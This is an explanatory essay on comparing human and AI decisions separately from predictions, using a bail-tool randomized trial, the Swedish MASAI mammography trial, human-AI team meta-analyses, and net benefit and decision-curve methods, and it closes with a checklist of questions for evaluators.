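Let K be the number of people in each group who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. K is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because people were assigned to them at random. The number of needless cash bails is K − 570 without the printout and K − 590 with it, so the printout prevented 20 of them, whatever K is. It also prevented ten errors of the first kind, in which a person commits a new crime after a signature bond. If a needless cash bail is c times as bad as one of these errors, the total benefit is 10 + 20c.

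The calculation assumes that the printout affects defendants' behaviour only through the commissioner's decision. Greiner and colleagues report that the commissioner usually mentioned the tool when announcing a decision, so defendants often knew about it. This knowledge would distort the results only if it changed what defendants did afterwards, and any such effect seems unlikely to have mattered much.

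In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error. They also looked for types of case in which the printout might help. Under their best rule, the commissioner would see it only when both risk scores were fairly high and the tool had flagged a risk of violence. That rule would reduce the error rate by one percentage point.

### The tool or a language model deciding alone

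The tool never decided a defendant's case alone in the trial, but researchers can still work out what it would have recommended in every case. Only the cases where its recommendation differed from the commissioner's decision affect the comparison.

In the group without printouts, the commissioner gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and the court recorded what they did. The commissioner gave cash bail to another 89 people for whom the tool recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows what they would have done if they had received one.

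Suppose 49 of the 195 committed a new crime, which is about the rate in the whole data set. The commissioner was then wrong about those 49 and the tool was wrong about the other 146, so the tool made 97 more errors. If all of the 89 would have committed a new crime on a signature bond, the tool was wrong about them too, for a total of 186 more errors than the commissioner. If none of them would have, the commissioner was wrong about all 89, and the tool made only eight more errors. The tool therefore made between eight and 186 more errors than the commissioner. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges by combining information from both groups.

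The researchers found that the tool alone would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail. It was unclear whether it would have prevented more new crimes after signature bonds. After allowing for chance, the commissioner's decisions were better if a needless cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime after a signature bond. In the preprint, the minimum ratio was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. Below these ratios, the researchers could not tell whose decisions were better. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

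This comparison tests the tool's recommendations, including the threshold for action built into them. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with the commissioner's 25%. The county could have raised the threshold and kept the same risk scores, but the trial's headline comparison doesn't show how well that would have worked.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and prompted it to choose between release and cash bail. Its choices were also harsher than the commissioner's and would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail. The prompt, which is reproduced in the preprint, instructed the model to release people if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was "too high", and to impose bail if the risk of a missed court date or new crime was "too high". The prompt gave no threshold for either risk, so the model's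 choices depended on its own weighting of the two.

The commissioner had more information, including a police affidavit and the lawyers' arguments. Llama 3 was also much weaker than today's models. Since nobody asked it for a probability, its harshness could reflect poor predictions, a low threshold or both.

### Why the outcomes did not change

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the full trial. The printout changed decisions. Among people whose risk of a new crime was rated 5 out of 6, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout and 58% when the commissioner did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

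A new crime followed 28% of cases with a printout and 27% of those without one. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly between the two groups.

They think the tool probably predicted poorly. People it scored as high-risk for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. A higher threshold might therefore have made the tool less harsh without making it good at choosing whom to release.

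The other likely explanation is that the choice between a signature bond and cash bail had little effect on misconduct. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, while the other 95% would do the same either way. If so, even perfect predictions could have reduced misconduct by at most about five percentage points.

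Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in how they count errors. If someone would commit a crime with or without cash bail, the method treats cash bail as the right decision, even though it would not prevent the crime. According to the preprint, Imai and colleagues' earlier framework separates these people from those whose crimes the decision could prevent. But it needs stronger assumptions, because nobody can observe what the same person would do under both decisions.

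Danser and colleagues conclude that the tool "simply had no effect", which is too strong. If the full trial had about 4,700 cases, as the size of the earlier sample implies, chance alone makes the difference in new crime uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the true effect could be anything from 1.5 points less crime to 3.5 points more. Because so few people responded to bail, any benefit was probably smaller than the trial could detect.

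### Mammograms in Sweden

Breast screening provides much better evidence that AI can improve real decisions. In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers assigned 105,915 women to either AI-supported screening or standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result.

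The software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers. In the table, the figures on cancers found and workload come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's paper, and the figures on recalls come from *Augmentation or erosion*.

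| Measure | With AI | Standard | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Prediction |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% | Prediction |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% | Prediction |
| Women recalled for more tests, among the first 80,033 | 2.2% | 2.0% | Action |
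| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Outcome |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – | Use of staff |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The trial's main aim was to show that AI support didn't increase them by more than 20%. The results are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met that aim. AI support may reduce interval cancers, but the trial doesn't establish that it does.

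The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The figures imply that the AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the groups were randomized, they should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Many of the extra cancers found at screening would probably otherwise have been found more than two years later, or never.

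Finding a cancer years earlier may save a life, but finding one that would never have caused harm leads to needless treatment. The expert panel notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it considers a sign of real benefit. Results from later screening rounds would be stronger evidence, because if doctors had found a group's cancers earlier, that group should have fewer left to find.

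The reduced workload is a different kind of benefit. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that screening programmes are short of radiologists and that new guidelines will add to their work. Standard screening requires 200 readings for every 100 women. A 44% reduction leaves 112, so only about 12 of the 100 women had a second reader. The clinic used the software's predictions to identify where a second reading was most likely to be useful.

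The results are unusually easy to act on because AI support saved radiologists time without a detectable increase in interval cancers or false alarms. A hospital therefore doesn't have to decide, as it normally would, how many hours of a radiologist's time should go toward avoiding one missed cancer. In weighing the outcomes, the main remaining concern is the possible harm from finding cancers that didn't need treatment.

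MASAI doesn't show how well the software would do alone, because radiologists read every mammogram. The trial also had no group in which just one radiologist read each mammogram without AI, so it can't separate how much the software helped radiologists detect cancers from the effect of changing who received a second reading.

### People and models working together

Both trials tested people working with a model. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 74 studies of such combinations, most of which had little in common with a court or clinic. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

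Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don’t* reports that the meta-analysis found AI alone did better at "decision-making tasks", while human-AI combinations did best at creative ones. The studies' tasks included classifying images and predicting house prices, which are prediction tasks even if people answer by choosing an option, so the result is weak evidence about decisions that depend on payoffs or scarce resources.

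Its standard is also stricter than many institutions need. If the law requires a judge to decide, a court needs to know whether the judge does better with the model than without it. A judge using the model can pass that test and still do worse than the model alone.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed all 74 studies and argue that most gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only ten studies included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

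The reanalysis measured how far the combination was ahead of the better of the two alone, in standard deviations.

| Conditions compared | No feedback on right answers | Feedback on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| AI explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Only the result for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. The pattern suggests that an explanation helps people who can check whether the AI tends to be right, and may mislead those who can't. But no study had randomly varied whether participants received feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

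### Where trials and other studies disagree

The Dane County results look much worse for algorithms than the simulated gains in New York. The simulation assumed that judges would follow the model and that jail would keep people from missing court. In Dane County, the commissioner departed from the tool's recommendation in about a quarter of cases after seeing it, and some people paid cash bail and went home. The New York researchers also trained their model on local records, whereas the Public Safety Assessment uses the same scoring everywhere. The trial therefore doesn't refute the claim that a better model could rank defendants more accurately than judges do.

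The Dane County result conflicts more sharply with Angelova and colleagues' estimate that 90% of judges in another city did worse than an algorithm. But that estimate holds release rates equal, so it compares only how well the judges and the algorithm rank defendants. The Dane County comparison also depends on how many people the commissioner and the tool would each send to cash bail. The tools and places differed too, so both results could be correct.

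In medicine, studies of written cases have found that a language model can score far above doctors without helping them much when they consult it. The Dane County trial also found little benefit from giving someone a model's output, though its tool predicted much less accurately. MASAI had a better result, perhaps because the clinic built the software's scores into its routine. Mammograms with low scores skipped the second reading, which saved staff time without having to persuade a radiologist to change a diagnosis. The trial did not test this explanation, since it did not compare different ways of using the scores.

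### What a trial can miss

Even a very large trial can miss a rare harm. If none of the 53,043 women in MASAI's AI group had suffered a particular harm, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 18,000. For the 948 cases with a printout in the Dane County analysis, the same calculation gives one in 316. A moderate effect on an uncommon outcome is also hard to detect. About 5% of people in the Dane County analysis committed a new violent crime, and a fall from 5% to 4% could easily have occurred by chance.

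Trial results may not carry over to other settings. MASAI took place in one country and covered one screening round, and less experienced radiologists might get different results (AJMC, 2026). The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so the trial can't show whether the software worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups.

Taking part in a trial can also change how people use a model. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that a judge who sees a score in only half of all cases may ignore it to treat everyone consistently, but might rely on it more if it were always available. They also suggest that judges may pay less attention to a tool that flags too many people as high-risk, or one that they have seen make mistakes. The trial's designer influences all of this by choosing how often to show the score,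 where to set its threshold and which model to use. These are hypotheses drawn from psychology, not findings about the Dane County commissioner, but in a simulation based on the trial's data, such choices changed the measured effect.

A judge may also apply what they have learned from the tool to cases where they don't see its output. Hanson told the researchers that growing familiarity with the tool made it easier to guess part of what a missing printout would have shown. If the guesses affected decisions, the two groups became more alike, and the trial underestimated the tool's effect.

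Long follow-up also means that the software may be outdated by the time a trial reports its results. MASAI, which used version 1.7, enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and reported interval cancers in January 2026. In a later study of Norwegian screening records, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Under MASAI's rule, a second radiologist would read more of those cancers with the newer version. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so the newer one may do little to reduce those.

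Researchers can run a new model on the cases from an old trial and estimate a range for how well it would have decided alone, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did with Llama 3. They can't do the same for a person working with the new model, because the old records don't show how that person would have responded to its advice.

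## How to test prediction and decision separately

An evaluator who plans a comparison in advance can collect information that old records lack. It is most useful to ask both the person and the model, for each case, how likely an outcome is and what they would do about it. The evaluator can then tell whether a bad result came from a wrong estimate or a poor choice.

### Name the action and its payoffs

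The evaluator should first write down which action the result will inform and who will take it. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a test. One of their examples is software that screens job applicants. A company that must not miss a strong candidate needs a different measure from one that mainly wants to filter out weak ones.

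The action also determines what to compare the model with. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a predictive model. For housing vouchers, that may be a fixed list of priority groups. Comparing the model with an expert's free judgment would then be of little use to the housing office.

The evaluator should assign a value to each outcome before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to pick a threshold that makes a preferred method win. The ratio of the harms from the two kinds of error is enough to set the action threshold. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure, so the threshold is a 20% probability of cancer.

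If people disagree about the ratio, the evaluator can state a range. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage*, a study of bleeding after tonsil surgery, used thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, chosen to be above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5% but below the point at which doing nothing would be unreasonable. Only the upper limit reflects a judgment about the consequences of acting or not acting. If closer monitoring adds little burden and a missed bleed can kill, acting at a predicted risk of 2% may be sensible however common bleeding is.

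### Ask for a probability and an action

Researchers should give both the human participants and the automated system the payoffs, the number of patients they may treat, and the rule for scoring their answers. Hullman and colleagues recommend paying participants by the same rule that researchers later use to judge their decisions. Of the 39 studies in their review that reported flaws in human decisions, only seven clearly did this throughout. In 14 studies, participants earned the same amount whatever they answered.

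The stated probability should not determine what happens to the patient. Suppose a hospital scans everyone with a risk above 10%, and a doctor who puts a patient's risk at 8% wants the scan anyway. Reporting 11% gets the patient scanned and worsens the doctor's expected Brier score by only 0.0009. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) builds on earlier research about experts who care about both their score and the resulting decision. Such experts may do better by reporting a probability they don't believe, even under a proper scoring rule.

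A different problem arises when only the chosen option produces an outcome, because an ordinary proper scoring rule then does not ensure truthful answers. Suppose a manager funds whichever of two projects an expert rates as more likely to succeed, then scores the expert's forecast for that project. The expert believes project A has a 60% chance of success and project B a 5% chance. If the expert reports these beliefs, the manager funds A and the expected Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. If the expert instead reports 4% for A and 5% for B, the manager funds B and the expected score is about 0.05. The expert therefore gets a better score by steering the manager towards a project that will almost certainly fail. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) discusses scoring rules designed for this situation.

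The evaluator can avoid both problems by using past cases that neither side has seen, or by hiding the probabilities from whoever makes the real decision.

### Match the conditions or report the differences

To find out who predicts better, the evaluator should give both sides the same cases, information and tools, and comparable time. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, describe researchers who claimed that software classified images better than humans after testing only one person. They recommend recruiting enough people from outside the research team, running a pilot, and reporting how much participants differ. They also recommend reporting false alarms and misses separately, which readers need to apply different payoffs.

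McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what AI developers should report about tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. If the developer compares a model with people, the report should cover:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them
- how much time they had and how much they typically used
- which tools they could use
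- what motivated them to do well, such as bonuses
- how their test differed from the model's

McCaslin and colleagues warn that people who lack time, tools or motivation will set an artificially low standard, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Their checklist has no separate item on how participants weighed different errors, although that could count as a difference between the two tests.

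The result of comparing people with an automated system depends on which tools the people can use. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build AI agents for business tasks. Two people attempted each task with a flexible four-hour limit, and they could use the Claude Code assistant with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the automated system. On most tasks the system scored below the stronger of the two people. This comparison is useful for a company whose staff already have an AI assistant, but it is weak evidence of what people can do alone. The system's score was the average of three successful builds, so if other builds failed, leaving them out favoured the system.

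The experts in *TasteVal* used Opus 4.8 to write code but were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the benchmark comes closer to measuring their own research judgment. They also spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before they started, which made a low human score less likely to reflect only unfamiliarity with the topic.

*ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025) describes several reporting checklists for medical research. One, for studies of language models in health care, has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, including the model's version, the prompts and people's role in the evaluation. These details help a reader work out whether the doctors and the model had the same job.

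### Score the actions by net benefit

The evaluator can score the probabilities with the Brier score and the actions by net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 as part of decision curve analysis. The formula, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives in an equivalent form, is

net benefit = (true alarms / N) − (false alarms / N) × t / (1 − t),

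where N is the number of patients and t is the action threshold. A true alarm here means treating someone who is ill, and a false alarm means treating someone who is not. The factor t / (1 − t) is the odds at the threshold. At a threshold of 10% the odds are 1 to 9, so a false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a true alarm.

Of the thousand patients described earlier, the doctor treated 400, of whom 130 were ill, for a net benefit of 0.130 − 0.270/9, or 0.100. The model labelled 100 patients as ill, of whom 70 were. Treating only those 100 gives a net benefit of 0.070 − 0.030/9, or 0.067, the same as treating everyone. The doctor and the model still have the same Brier score, 0.0975. Lowering the model's cutoff for treatment from 50% to 10% selects the same 400 patients the doctor treated and raises the net benefit to 0.100.

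A net benefit of 0.100 is equivalent to treating 100 ill patients in every 1,000 patients, with no needless treatments. The doctor's lead of 0.033 is equivalent to treating 33 more ill patients per 1,000, or giving 300 fewer needless treatments.

An evaluator who is unsure of the payoffs can repeat the calculation at other thresholds. In the table, only the payoffs change, and each side's choice of patients stays the same.

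| Threshold | How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm | Doctor's choices | Model's labels | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times as bad | 0.116 | 0.068 | 0.116 |
| 10% | 9 times | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 20% | 4 times | 0.063 | 0.063 | −0.050 |
| 30% | 2.3 times | 0.014 | 0.057 | −0.200 |
| 50% | Equally bad | −0.140 | 0.040 | −0.680 |

The doctor's choices are better if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Below that ratio, the model's labels are better.

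Decision curve analysis normally applies each new threshold to the probabilities, so changing the threshold also changes which patients are selected for treatment. The doctor and the model would score the same at every threshold on such a curve. An evaluator needs both the curve, to compare how useful the probabilities could be, and the table, to compare the decisions each side made.

The curve is particularly useful when other measures of prediction conflict. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One was better at ranking men by risk, but its probabilities were somewhat inaccurate. A doctor can't tell from those two facts which model to use, but net benefit at the doctor's own threshold reflects both the ranking and the accuracy of the probabilities.

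Net benefit doesn't account for shortages. If the hospital has only 200 treatments, the evaluator should compare only plans that use 200 or fewer. The doctor's best plan then scores 0.078, which is still better than following the model's labels.

### Decide how to handle missing outcomes

The evaluator should also say in advance how to handle cases with no known outcome. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, doctors sent home 50 people whom a model would have flagged for treatment, and nobody knows whether they were ill. At a threshold of 10%, treating them would raise net benefit by 0.050 if all of them were ill, and lower it by about 0.006 if none were. The evaluator can report that whole range, or follow up a random sample of the people sent home. Treating them is worthwhile if more than five of the 50 are ill, so even a rough estimate may be enough to decide.

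This works when the action doesn't affect the outcome the evaluator is counting, as when a doctor decides whether to treat a disease that is already present. Jail can stop someone from missing court, so measuring the effect of detention requires comparing similar defendants who received different decisions. Evaluators can measure the effect of a model's advice by providing it at random, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did, but this usually gives only a range for how well the model would do alone.

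### Cross the probabilities with the rules

To find the cause of a low net benefit, the evaluator can combine each side's probabilities with each side's action threshold, the probability above which that side acts.

Suppose we compare three models with the doctor on the thousand patients. Model A has the right probabilities but acts only above 50%. Model B acts above 10%, as the doctor does, but puts the middle group's risk at 9% when it is 20%. Model C makes both mistakes. All three treat the same 100 high-risk patients, so we can't tell them apart by their actions alone. The table gives the net benefit of each combination at a threshold of 10%.

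| Probabilities | Rule for acting | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | Doctor's | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Doctor's | Model's | 0.067 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| Model's | Doctor's | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Model's | Model's | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

Model A uses the wrong decision rule, and giving it the doctor's rule is enough to correct it. Model B needs more accurate probabilities. Model C needs both changes. An evaluator who only lowered model C's threshold to 10% would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that the original threshold was fine.

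Two faults can also cancel out. Suppose a fourth model gives the middle group a probability of 9% but treats anyone above 8%. It treats the right 400 patients because its low threshold makes up for its low estimates. Giving it the doctor's 10% threshold would reduce its net benefit from 0.100 to 0.067. Anyone who replaces a model's threshold should therefore check its probabilities first.

If a doctor has never put their treatment rule into words, the evaluator can estimate it by finding the cut-off in the doctor's stated probabilities that best separates treated patients from untreated ones. Ideally, the evaluator estimates the rule on one set of cases and calculates net benefit on another, so that the rule isn't tested on chance patterns it may have been fitted to.

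The evaluator can also compare the net benefit of the doctor's real actions with that of applying the estimated rule to the doctor's stated probabilities. If the real actions have a higher net benefit, the doctor probably uses information that the stated probabilities leave out. If it is lower, the doctor may be inconsistent or may have aims that the payoffs omit, such as sparing frail patients a harsh treatment. As with the bail judges, the evaluator has to limit which aims can excuse a lower net benefit.

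### Compare both sides with the best possible result

Even a perfect decision-maker makes mistakes when the evidence is incomplete, so a score can look poor even when nobody could have done much better. Hullman and colleagues found that researchers rarely compared their participants with the best attainable result. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), from the same research group, shows how to calculate that result.

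In their example, people look at weather forecasts and decide whether to salt a car park. Salting on a night that stays above freezing costs 10 points, and failing to salt on a freezing night costs 100. The four forecasts are equally common and give freezing risks of about 1%, 5%, 11% and 16%. Someone who knows only the average risk, about 8%, should never salt and can expect to lose 7.96 points a night, which is the baseline. Someone who uses the forecasts perfectly salts on the two riskier kinds of night and can expect to lose 5.69, which is the benchmark. The forecasts are therefore worth at most 2.27 points a night. A participant who loses 6 points a night has obtained 86% of that possible gain, even though the result seems poor compared with a perfect score of zero.

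Wu and colleagues also use these figures to check a study before running it. If participants receive $1 a night minus one cent per point lost, they earn about 92 cents by ignoring the forecasts and about 94 cents by using them perfectly. With only about two cents to gain, participants may ignore the forecasts to save effort, so their choices are weak evidence that they can't read a forecast.

For the thousand patients, the baseline is to treat everyone, because their average risk of 16% is above the 10% threshold. Treating everyone gives a net benefit of 0.067, compared with 0.100 for the benchmark. The model's 50% rule therefore achieves none of the possible gain from knowing which patients are at higher risk, even though the model's probabilities are perfect.

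Wu and colleagues divide any shortfall into two parts. Belief loss arises when people fail to distinguish between cases, and optimisation loss arises when they could tell them apart but chose badly. To separate the two, the researchers calculate how well a perfect decision-maker would do after seeing only the participants' answers. They warn that this is of limited use when the answers are just yes or no. In the thousand-patient example, this calculation would count the model's whole shortfall as belief loss, because the yes-or-no labels don't show that the model could tell the middle group from the low-risk one. Asking for probabilities as well avoids this mistake.

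Hullman and colleagues distinguish three causes of mistaken beliefs: starting with the wrong idea of how common something is, misreading the evidence, and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. An evaluator can check for the first by asking participants for a probability before showing them any details of the case.

Similar benchmarks can show why someone uses an AI system's advice badly. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish between following the advice too often or too rarely and following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a person and an AI system disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. Based on the evidence, the AI has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 30% chance on each of the other 50.

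| Whose answer the person uses | Times the person follows the AI | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always the AI's | 100 | 60 |
| The AI's on the first 50 only | 50 | 80 |
| The AI's on the first 50 and on 30 others | 80 | 68 |
| The AI's on 50 chosen at random | 50 | 50 |

The person in the third row follows the AI too often. The person in the last row follows it exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker but can't tell when the AI is likely to be right, so urging that person to trust it more, or to trust it less, would not solve the problem.

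*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses the same approach to measure how much a piece of available information could improve the decisions a person or an AI system already makes. If the possible improvement is close to zero, there is little reason to add the information to the screen.

### Objections

A hospital has to treat some patients and not others, and any threshold it uses implies a ratio of how bad a miss is to how bad a false alarm is. Counting all errors equally assumes a ratio of one to one. Many people doubt that anyone can state the payoffs, and according to *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, the gains and losses behind net benefit are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Evaluators can still use a range of thresholds to check whether a disagreement about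 the ratio matters. People who think a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm and people who think it is 15 times as bad would both prefer the doctor's choices to the model's labels. The evaluator can report that the preference changes at a ratio of four and leave the choice of ratio to the people responsible for the patients.

People may also be unable to put their beliefs into numbers, as the doctors who greatly overestimated the risk of breast cancer showed. The evaluator can still check whether such a doctor distinguishes well between patients. If 20% of the patients to whom the doctor gives a 50% risk turn out to be ill, the evaluator can replace 50% with 20%, do the same for the doctor's other answers, and apply these corrections to new cases. If net benefit then rises close to the benchmark, the doctor recognises who is at higher risk but uses the scale badly. The evaluator can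 also avoid numbers by showing the doctor two patients at a time and asking which is more likely to be ill.

Asking for a probability might also change the decision. A doctor who has just written "4%" may hesitate to order a scan they would otherwise have ordered. The evaluator can measure this by randomly asking some doctors only for an action and others for both a probability and an action, then comparing the actions. With a model, the evaluator can ask the two questions in separate sessions so that neither answer influences the other. This precaution is worthwhile because the small language models that Yamin and colleagues tested gave different probabilities when the question mentioned costs.

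The last objection is that fully matching the conditions removes what makes a machine useful. A model can read thousands of records without getting tired, and a test of 20 records with a generous time limit would hide that advantage. The same test could also hide a doctor's advantage in being able to examine the patient. Cowley and colleagues accept that a study should sometimes measure fatigue. Similarly, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that how far to standardise prompts and settings across models depends on the purpose of the test, though it recommends always grading the answers in the same way.

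It is often best to run two comparisons. In the first, both sides have the same evidence and enough time, which shows who predicts better from it. In the second, each side works as it would in practice, and the evaluator counts staff time, delays and computing costs among the payoffs. A hospital choosing a system needs the second result most, but the first helps to explain it and may show whether the hospital would gain more from a better model or from giving its doctors more time.

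### Questions to ask when someone claims that one side won

- What will somebody do differently because of this result, and what would they do without the model?
- Did each side give a probability, an action or both?
- What information, tools and time did each side have?
- Was the right answer a fact, or somebody else's decision?
- How much worse was one kind of error than the other, and did both sides know this?
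- Which cases have no known outcome, and which did the researchers leave out?
- Would the other side win at a different but reasonable threshold?
- How much better did the winner do than treating everyone alike, and how close did it come to the best possible result?
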